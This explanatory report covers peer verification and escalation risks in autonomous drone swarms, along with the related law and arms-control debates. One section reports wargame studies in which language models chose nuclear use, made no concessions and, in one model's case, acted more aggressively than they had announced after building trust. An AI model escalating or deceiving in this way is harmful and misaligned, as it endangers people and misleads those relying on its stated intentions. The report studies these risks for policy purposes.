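Every 500 seconds, or when the contract triggers a check, each robot examines the others' recent estimates. If three or more are nearly identical, it flags those robots as suspected colluders. Otherwise it looks for outliers. A vote begins once at least half of the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, have proposed one. Each eligible robot then submits a list of suspects. After five more blocks, the contract removes any robot that is on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it.

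New robots served a probation period before they could vote. They had to contribute one valid estimate in one setting and ten in the other. Founding members could vote from the start, even if they gave false information.

Three simulated experiments compared the two settings, with ten one-hour runs per condition. The rate of right removals is the share of liars the swarm had removed by the end, and the rate of wrong removals is the share of honest robots it had removed. Blatant liars always reported 0%, while subtle ones reported about nine percentage points below the group's average.

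| Experiment | Starting members | Robots added | Removals with ten estimates of probation, compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars already inside | 8 honest, 4 liars | Three per removal, each with a 50% chance of being a liar | Similar rate of right removals for blatant liars and a much higher one for subtle liars, with fewer wrong removals |
| Attempted takeover | 12 honest | Two liars after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, plus two per removal | More right removals and fewer wrong ones for both types of liar |
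| Growth with mixed newcomers | 12 honest | More robots at the same five times, plus two per removal, each with a 50% chance of being a liar | Similar or higher rate of right removals, with fewer wrong ones |

The attempted takeover shows most clearly why probation matters. At their peak, liars made up to 80% of the swarm with the longer probation and 100% with the shorter one. With the longer probation, honest robots still controlled the votes, and the liars' share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more liars were joining. With the shorter one, liars voted out the founding robots, the only ones allowed to add blocks to the ledger. The ledger could then stall, and the swarm could not remove anyone else without new blocks.

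Subtle liars were harder to deal with. When they were present from the start, they made up about a third of the swarm at both the beginning and the end, and the swarm removed more honest robots than it did when the liars were blatant. The group's estimate still stayed within five percentage points of the truth. The collusion test was part of the problem. Honest robots' estimates also became nearly identical as they converged on the right answer, so the test could flag them. For the same reason, such a test might flag drones that all correctly reported the same target position.

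The takeover experiment also used physical robots, starting with eight in a one-square-metre arena and adding more, up to a maximum of 24. The number of robots changed much as it did in matching simulations, but each combination of liar type and probation period had only one run, which is too few to establish removal rates. No experiment here involved aircraft or weapons.

### Eight minutes against ten seconds

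A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers ten kilometres in the 500 seconds between reviews, and needs only ten seconds to cover the last 200 metres to a target. The physical robots reviewed each other every 150 seconds, long enough for the same drone to fly three kilometres. Shortening the interval would help only up to a point, because five blocks at a minimum of 15 seconds each take another 75 seconds.

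A membership vote cannot stop an attack already under way, but it could keep a drone from voting on later attacks or receiving the group's plans. Actions needed within seconds must rely on the lock on the firing circuit, the onboard safety controller and default actions that the commander set before launch. Strobel and colleagues similarly suggest that robots could process time-critical data locally and use the ledger for safety-critical data.

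### Who writes the rules, and who may change them

In the membership experiments, human designers fixed the voting threshold, the voting period and the length of probation. The robots could decide which robots to remove but could not change these rules. The DAO study proposes that future swarms might change their own rules. A change would need a larger majority than a routine vote and would take effect after a compulsory delay, during which a human supervisor could reject it if it was malicious. The study also suggests that humans keep control of thresholds, the conditions for an emergency pause and the list of actions that need a human signature.

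A delay for human review does not protect against a bad decision when jamming has cut the link to the supervisor. Even a seemingly cautious rule change could help the enemy. If the five peers raised their approval threshold from three to four, for example, the captured pair could block every attack. Letting the drones exclude members that stop responding and decide by a majority of the rest is also risky. As in a partition, the captured drones could end up with enough votes, in this case because the enemy had jammed uncompromised ones. An armed swarm that is out of contact is safer with rules fixed at launch, including rules for what to do after losses.

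The DAO design also allows each robot to keep its method of detecting liars secret, so that liars cannot learn to evade it. This makes sense for a swarm whose robots have different owners. In a military group, however, a commander who did not know the grounds for expulsion could not test the rule before launch or predict which drones it would remove. One compromise would be to give the commander the methods but withhold them from the other drones, although the enemy could still extract a method from any drone it captured.

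### How a wrongly expelled machine returns

In the membership experiments, a removed robot stopped taking part in the ledger, its tokens went to the robots that had voted against it, and the others ignored its data. The rules included no appeal or readmission. *Swarm Oracle* avoids permanent exclusion for ordinary faults because fault detectors make mistakes. A robot that has lost tokens can keep reporting and regain its influence if its reports are right. *Swarm Oracle* does suggest permanent expulsion for robots that physically attack others.

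An armed drone could rejoin the group in stages. The group might first accept its reports without counting them, and compare them with what other drones observed. If the reports agreed, the drone passed attestation, and its reported position matched independent measurements, the group could restore its vote. This would suit a drone that entered a forbidden zone because of a false GPS signal and later recovered its correct position.

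Probation would be a weak barrier to a captured drone, which could behave well until it ended. Readmission should therefore require stronger evidence than continued membership, just as the distributed Simplex design requires a larger safety margin to hand control back than to keep it. Permission to fire should be restored last, and the safest rule is to withhold it until a human operator has inspected the drone or at least regained contact with it. If the verdict was wrong, the group loses one weapon for the rest of the mission but can still use the drone's observations.

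## When the machines belong to different states

Peer verification is simplest when one commander issues every drone's certificate, approves its software and writes its constraints. Allies would have to agree on all of this before their machines could check each other. Enemies will probably agree on none of it, and the main worry is that their machines could react to each other too quickly for people to step in. Evidence is scarce in both cases. No published trial seems to have tested whether one country's armed drones can check another's, and the evidence on hostile machines comes from wargames, simulations and a comparison with the stock market.

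### What allies would have to share

Suppose state A supplies six of the ten drones and its ally, state B, supplies four. Verifying identity is the easiest part. Each state signs certificates for its own drones and gives the other the public key needed to check them. Each also has to tell the other quickly when it cancels a certificate, for instance after losing a drone.

Software is harder. B can give A the expected hash for attestation without revealing any code. But a match would show only that the drone runs the software B approved, and that software might still ignore the zone around the hospital. To rule that out, A would have to read the code or test the drone. B might refuse, because the code could reveal which targets the drone's sensors miss. A joint team could test the drone and sign a statement linking the hash to the results, but every software update would need a new test.

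Rules of engagement may be the hardest to share, because allies can have good reasons for different rules. Suppose state A lets its drones finish an attack after losing contact, while state B requires new human approval. A drone from B that applied B's rules would report a violation by A's drone even though A's drone had followed A's rules. The allies could avoid this by having the machines check each other only on rules that both states accept, such as a common list of forbidden zones. Even that list is sensitive, because an enemy who extracted it from a captured drone would learn where to park vehicles safely.

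Mixed ownership also changes the voting. With a quorum of seven, A's six drones cannot convict one of B's four without a vote from at least one of B's other drones. But if B's government withdraws its drones mid-mission, A's six can't reach any verdict. The quorum tolerates only three captured drones, and an enemy who corrupted B's software supplier could control all four of B's at once. Drones that two countries built separately may share fewer flaws, although the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes while working independently.

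Existing coalition standards mostly deal with identity, and identification can still fail, as it did for the British Tornado in 2003. Common message formats are a problem even within one army, as the US Army's hackathon showed. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). It can help allies agree on principles, but someone would still have to turn them into conditions that a drone can test.

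### Why enemies cannot hold a joint vote

The agreement methods for unreliable networks work only if more than two thirds of the machines are uncompromised. Two hostile groups of five drones cannot meet that condition, because each side has to assume that all five of the other's drones may send false messages. The groups also have no common rule to vote on, since five drones defending a bridge and five attacking it have opposite orders even if they agree on every fact.

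Signatures would help very little. If the two states had exchanged public keys, a signature could prove which side sent a message such as "this drone is returning to base", but the message might be a trick to let the drone get closer. No authority over both states exists to punish a lie.

Still, enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war, or a wider war, that neither chose. Two patrols that meet near a disputed border may both have orders to show strength without starting a fight, but machines may start one anyway.

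### The "flash war" argument

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated systems escalate before people can stop it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, sets out most of the argument that this could happen. Armed forces want to act faster than their opponents, so each side automates more of its responses. The two sides' machines then react to each other in ways nobody could test beforehand, because rival states don't share their software. A minor accident or a poor tactical decision could then grow into a much larger conflict before a commander understands what has happened.

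An autonomous system can start a fight while following its rules exactly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A soldier would probably understand that the shots were meant to prevent a fight.

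Stopping the exchange may be difficult too. A drone with no communications link cannot receive a recall order, so it may go on attacking after the two governments have agreed to a ceasefire. CNAS gives the Battle of New Orleans as an earlier example of this problem. American and British troops fought it after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly. The other side must also choose its response without knowing whether a drone opened fire on a leader's orders or by mistake.

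A separate argument concerns how such encounters begin. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that governments will start small conflicts more readily if they risk machines instead of soldiers, and that more small conflicts mean more chances for one to spread. On this view, making the weapons more reliable would not remove the danger, because governments would be even more willing to start conflicts with reliable machines.

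### A simple model of ten exchanges

A small model shows what the flash war argument depends on. It is an illustration and does not describe any real weapon. Suppose each side answers every attack with r times the force it has just met. If the first attack has force F₀, the force after n exchanges is:

Fₙ = rⁿ × F₀

If r is 1.2, ten exchanges multiply the force by about 6.2. If r is 0.8, they reduce it to about 0.11 of the original. The two sides need not use the same multiplier, and the product of the two then decides the result:

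| One side's multiplier | The other side's multiplier | Force after ten exchanges, compared with the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 times |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 times |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 times |

So one side can stop the growth alone, but only if its restraint outweighs the other's aggression. Sensor errors can also cause escalation that neither side intends. Suppose each side means to answer with 0.9 times the force it met, but its sensors overestimate each attack by 20%. The real multiplier is then 1.08, and the force doubles in about nine exchanges.

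The formula does not include speed. Ten exchanges take five seconds if machines answer every half second and 100 minutes if people answer every ten minutes, but the final force is the same in both cases. Speed matters because it removes the time somebody might use to change r. If the machines were restrained, a fast exchange would fade quickly.

The model leaves out a lot, including the limited supply of weapons. Ten drones with one warhead each can make only ten attacks, so a larger spiral would need other forces to join in. Commanders also change their minds, and a real response may jump from nothing to a massive strike at some threshold instead of growing smoothly. Nobody has published a measured value of r for a fielded weapon.

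### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Writers on autonomous weapons often compare a flash war to a "flash crash", in which trading programs drive prices down within minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this comparison and warns that systems that pass their tests separately could still cause a catastrophe together. The best-documented flash crash happened in the US on 6 May 2010. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

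At 2:32 p.m., in a market that was already falling, one large trader started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began selling them, largely to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

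At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, some to a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The crash supports part of the flash war argument. Automated systems reacted to each other's output, and no person could have sorted it out in 14 seconds. But the episode began with a badly designed order from one trader, and the other programs were built to make money, not to retaliate.

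The comparison is weakest in how the episode ended. All the orders for these contracts went through one exchange, which could halt every participant at the same moment, so nobody lost by stopping. Two opposing armies have no such operator. A state can program its own drones to pause, but if the enemy's drones keep attacking, pausing may only make the state's drones easier to destroy. States also can't undo a missile strike the way exchanges could cancel bad trades afterwards.

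FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the market's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event. The first attack between two armies would be that kind of event.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

In 2020 the research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The players also changed their machines' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment.

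That second result is a problem for anyone who hopes that states will keep close control of their machines, because handing control to a machine can make a threat convincing by making it harder to back down. The study also suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. A single game can show that such a spiral is possible among plausible players, but not how often one would happen.

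### Crisis simulations with language models

More recent experiments replace the human players with large language models. These models are a poor substitute for the targeting software in a small drone, and most of the experiments cast them as national leaders. The experiments are still relevant because armed forces are beginning to use such models for planning. Kekatos and colleagues also used them for planning in their simulated reconnaissance platforms.

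In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and, at the same time, chose a real one, which could be different. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model made a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

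Payne also built in accidents. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. This is close to the situation that worries Horowitz and Scharre, in which a state can see what its enemy's machine did but not whether anyone intended it. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In both games in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident then escalated. Players sometimes tried to benefit from their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

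GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole jump, but a model that looked safe in one kind of test still behaved very differently in another.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with simpler questions. It put multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a random order, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A commander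 who tested such a model once would therefore not learn much about what it would recommend the next time.

Two other experiments suggest that the set-up may matter as much as the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when Red also received an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

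Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to reduce escalation in a wargame adapted from Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested had escalated at the start. They had one small model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. The average escalation score was 6.37 without intervention. It fell to 3.33 when they made the model's output less random, and to 2.76 when they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs per setting are limited evidence for that conclusion.

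These results suggest that r in the simple model is partly a design choice, since goals, deadlines and a few lines of instructions can raise or lower it. That is encouraging for designers, but it also means that a system can pass its tests and then behave differently once a commander gives it a new objective. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

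### An incidents agreement for machines

Rival navies faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when American and Soviet ships harassed each other at close range. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. According to HCSS (2021), a research centre in The Hague, it set a code of conduct on non-interference, advance notice and sharing information, and the two sides meet every year to discuss how it has worked. The agreement does not limit either navy's size or exercises, which probably made it easier to sign.

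Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement along the same lines. It would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, so that an accident is less likely to turn into a crisis. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for such an agreement, because the technology is good enough to matter and its final form can still be influenced.

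Such an agreement could close a gap in the existing 1972 accord. CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter dumping fuel on a drone and flying in front of it. These actions would have broken the accord if the drone had had a crew.

Rules of this kind could suit machines quite well. A minimum distance, a ban on mock attacks or a closed area can all be written as conditions on position and speed, which neighbouring drones can measure. Peer verification would have a role even between enemies, because each side's drones would check their own group against the agreed rules, and neither side would have to share keys or trust the other's reports. The other side would see only the resulting behaviour, as is also true of ships.

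The record of such agreements is mixed. CNAS's 2021 paper notes that agreements between India and China did not prevent the deadly clashes on their border in 2020. But both sides generally kept to earlier promises not to use firearms there, which probably saved lives. Attempts to agree on rules for cyberspace have achieved less, because the major powers do not clearly want the same things. In the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre likewise questions whether the United States, Russia and China have any room for agreement on autonomous weapons. War on the Rocks reports that, in scenario exercises, measures like these seemed likely to fail in a full-blown crisis. They look more useful for peacetime patrols than for a war like the one in Ukraine.

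### Signals that a machine can recognise

Patrols are less likely to misread each other if they use signals with fixed meanings. CNAS's 2021 paper suggests marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are. Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS proposes a way for an uncrewed vehicle to signal that its owner has lost control of it. If a drone giving that signal strayed across a border, the other side might treat the incident as a fault instead of an attack. The report also proposes agreed zones that armed uncrewed vehicles would not enter.

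The obvious weakness is that a state could lie, sending the signal from a drone it still controls to get it past the defences. Payne's simulations show how such a strategy might work. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built up trust. At middle levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time.

A signal is more convincing if sending it puts the sender at a disadvantage. A drone that turns back gives up its position, and the other side can confirm this with its own sensors instead of trusting a message. A drone that has lost control may not be able to turn, so the proposed signal would be least credible in the situation it was designed for. The receiving side could still act on the signal by holding fire only while the drone stays outside some minimum distance.

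### Limits on response, and hotlines

States can also limit their own machines without any agreement. Suppose the first attack is ten shots and each reply fires 1.2 times as many shots as the attack it answers. Ten replies add up to about 312 shots. If neither side's machines may fire more than 20 shots in one reply, the total is about 184, because the exchange continues but the replies stop growing. If the machines must instead wait for a human decision after the third reply, they will have fired about 44 shots in reply by then.

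A limit like this applies to the whole group, like the ten drones' limit of 60 messages a minute, and neighbours could count shots more easily than they could judge intentions. But an enemy who knows that a swarm will stop firing after three replies can plan a fourth attack. Keeping the limit secret removes that danger, though a secret limit cannot reassure anyone. Commanders might reasonably accept strict limits for a border patrol and looser ones for drones that protect a city from missiles.

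The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A call between leaders takes far longer than ten automated exchanges, so a hotline cannot stop a flash war in its first seconds. It could stop people from escalating the conflict afterward, if one side explains that its drones fired by mistake and the other believes it.

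The call would also have to reach the machines. If a drone has no link, the only remedy is an instruction given before launch, such as to return home after 20 minutes without contact. A ceasefire would then take effect within 20 minutes plus the flight time home. The same instruction would let an enemy send drones home by jamming them, so armed forces may not want to use it during a battle.

### Will commanders restrain their machines?

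Sceptics think much of this worry assumes foolish commanders. Horowitz gives their case in detail, mainly for nuclear forces. Armed forces want weapons that work, which rules out any that might start a war by accident. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. AI in critical systems is hard to validate, which is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Automation might even help, because detecting a missile launch faster would give people more time to think.

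Competition can push cautious people to take risks. Each side may cut back on testing because it fears that the other already has. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals built machines that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. According to CNAS's 2021 paper, this pressure is likely to be strongest just before and during wars, and may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

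The war in Ukraine provides some evidence for this reply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners in March 2026 so they could train AI models. It also reports that Ukraine's defence minister said "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems". But most drones in that war still have a human pilot, and the paper treats the case as an illustration of the pressure, not as proof.

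Horowitz takes a position between the two camps. He argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and then too little, and that states will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. By that reasoning, the danger is greatest early on, when a state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive puts too much trust in an immature system.

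The sceptics' argument seems strongest for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could destroy the state that made it. It is much weaker for cheap drones. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, so whoever sent them had already given up the ability to call them back. If one hit the wrong target, the harm fell on Ukrainian civilians and hardly at all on its owner. The same drone on patrol along a border in peacetime could draw its owner into a war, which gives a commander a much better reason to restrain it.

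## Legal duties, human responsibility and inspection after the fact

Commanders have legal duties even when restraint is not in their own interest. People who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target. If drones that are out of contact check each other's targets, the legal questions are whether those checks count toward this duty and who is responsible when they fail.

### Verifying a target

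The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and it is also customary law. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no rule protects it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty into four elements:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
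2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three steps concerned.

The fourth element matters because the duty applies to a particular object. The fact that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the shape in a drone's camera is a launcher rather than a lorry. The duty continues until the attack begins, and it requires effort but not success. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty".

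Sari uses two weapons to show how people and machines can share the work of targeting. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares any radar signal it detects with a stored library, and dives on a match. People decide beforehand that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon finds a particular one. The second weapon is the SPICE-250, a guided munition that recognises targets in camera images. Sari imagines it searching for several kinds of target and choosing among them. The Harpy identifies a radar by the emission that defines the category, whereas the camera system relies on learned visual features that are only a proxy for the legal category.

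### What a peer's check could add

A second drone could contribute to three of the four elements. It could gather information by photographing the target from another angle. If one drone finds a launcher and another attacks it, a second drone could also help with individuation, since somebody has to confirm that both have the same vehicle in view. It could help to assess reliability, but only if its evidence is sufficiently independent. Denmark's military manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other. An expert manual on air warfare says attackers should also allow for enemy disinformation, which in a swarm would include messages from captured drones.

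Suppose one drone's match makes it 80% likely that a vehicle is a launcher, and the commander requires 95% before an attack. A second drone confirms 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of lorries. If the two drones' errors are independent, a confirmation raises the probability to about 97%. If half of the lorries that fooled the first drone also fool the second, it raises the probability to only about 88%, and the attack should not go ahead.

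Peers can contribute much less to legal characterisation, because people normally decide it in advance for a whole category and peers can only apply that decision.

The law might require a useful peer check. Sari argues that if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires their involvement, other things being equal. By the same logic, a commander would need a good reason to switch off a quick and reliable peer check. This extends Sari's argument from people to machines, and no court appears to have tested the extension.

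Verification must also come before the proportionality assessment, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm without knowing the target and its surroundings. Sari concludes that when a weapon selects its own target, the proportionality rule applies only after launch. The weapon could then return the decision to a person, which a jammed swarm cannot do. It could make the assessment itself, but current AI systems are not sophisticated enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Peers would help with this last option, since any drone that spotted a bystander could call off the attack. But a captured drone could then stop attacks by reporting bystanders who are not there.

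### At launch or at the moment of attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the legal assessments before they activate the weapon. As Sari describes this position, the attack starts at activation, so people must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make in the area and period in which it is active. Peer checks could make that forecast more reliable but could not perform the legal assessment in flight. Marco Sassòli, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, also accepts that planners can be far from an attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them.

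Sari counters that the commander has no particular object to verify at launch. If only people may verify targets, and they cannot finish before launch, then no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would let machines perform any or all of the four elements if they are reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. A peer check could then be part of how a commander fulfils the duty.

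Sari's point about timing is persuasive, but showing that any existing swarm is reliable enough would require error rates for peer checks in combat, which nobody has published.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. In the paper's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time, then returns to civilian use before the strike. A second drone's camera might not reveal that change any better than the first one's.

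A swarm with an unknown number of captured members could easily fail a predictability test if its votes decide what to attack. It would have a better chance if a commander set the area, period and type of target in advance, and votes could only stop attacks within those limits. The limits would restrict what the uncompromised drones could do, however the vote went. But an encounter with a hostile swarm would still be unpredictable, because the commander does not know how the other side's software will react.

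### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out US policy. Sari (2026) cites the version dated 25 January 2023. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It does not require a person to approve each target. A peer machine's vote cannot replace the operator's judgement, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

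Critics object that this wording mentions human judgement without specifying what would ensure it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) pointed out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the directive's first version relied on an operator to "select" targets but did not explain what selecting involves. The operator might have to move a cursor over the target, or just say "Go" when the machine offers a single group. The 2023 version still distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator has selected the targets, so the ambiguity remains.

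Gubrud and Altmann would require an unmistakable physical action to select a target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. The operator in Auterion's demonstration, who picked five patches of pixels and then pressed a button, would probably have met that requirement. They also want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine recognition, which is much harder with a swarm.

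A flexible standard has some merit, because shooting down a missile and searching a town need different kinds of supervision. Sari accepts this about "context-appropriate" human involvement, a similar phrase used in the UN talks, but calls the phrase an "empty shell" until states specify which tasks a machine may perform.

### Who answers for a vote

*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, provides that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The June 2026 version kept this principle. A drone or a majority of drones therefore cannot be held responsible, but the principle does not determine which person should be.

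Suppose an attack needs approval from three of five peer drones, and two captured drones and one mistaken one approve an attack on a civilian lorry. The people who made this possible include the commander who launched the swarm, the officer who set the approval threshold and the engineers who tested the recognition software. The British military manual, which Sari cites, assigns the duty of precaution to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out. By that criterion, the officer who set the threshold shares the duty, because they could have required four approvals.

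Requiring four approvals would have made it much harder for the captured pair to get a forbidden attack approved, so an investigator could reasonably ask why the officer chose three. The officer might answer that the pair could then have blocked every attack. That could be a good answer if the officer weighed the risk before launch and recorded the reasons.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who made a reasonable choice that turned out badly may have committed no crime. The state is easier to hold responsible because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces, though holding it responsible may bring compensation without punishing anyone.

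If the captured pair withholds permission to intercept an incoming missile and soldiers die, the failure to fire does not breach the duty of verification, because that duty restricts attacks. The commander may still have to answer under national military law. If civilians die, Article 58 of Additional Protocol I may apply, since it requires feasible precautions to protect civilians under a party's control. Commanders therefore have more reason under international law to fear a wrong approval than a wrong refusal.

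One solution is to exempt missile interception from the vote. Gubrud and Altmann want to ban autonomous attacks but would allow automatic defence against incoming projectiles when people cannot react in time, as long as a person supervises it. The exemption should be narrow, or a captured drone could gain permission to fire by labelling an attack as defence.

The December draft also asks states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. A swarm would probably comply if it expelled a captured drone under rules fixed at launch, but probably not if it voted to lower its own threshold for attacks.

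### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States negotiate on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which takes decisions by consensus. The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, one day after the date of a revised draft listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The full title of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, refers to the result with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)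 that the report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Supporters wanted the review conference in November to start those negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as supporting "or open to" negotiating one, and reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol.

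The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

Because of this opposition, the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The states that blocked a treaty mandate can also block a binding result in 2028.

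The December 2025 draft has no provision on how autonomous weapons interact with each other. The chair's September summary of the adopted report does not mention the subject either, though a summary could leave out a single clause. The ICRC's August list of missing elements mostly covers types of target and attacks on people.

The December draft may cover interaction within a swarm indirectly. It characterises a LAWS as a combination of "one or more weapons" with other components, so ten drones that vote on attacks could count as one system. Its proposed limits on duration, area and number of engagements would then apply to the whole group. This reading does not extend to two hostile swarms, which are clearly separate systems, and their reactions to each other are the main concern in the flash war argument.

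### A sealed record of each attack

Under the December draft, each state must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations, which means that it investigates itself. Gubrud and Altmann propose an outside check as part of a treaty that would ban autonomous attacks but permit remotely controlled ones. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, because its owner could activate one with a software switch. Inspectors would instead check after an attack whether a person had ordered it:

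1. The control console records the images shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console stores the time and a hash of the record, the kind of digital fingerprint also used in attestation. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are public.
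3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times. The state keeps the full records.
5. If evidence suggests an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the stored hash.

A mismatch would reveal that someone had altered the record. If the weapon fired before the operator gave the order, the order cannot have caused the attack.

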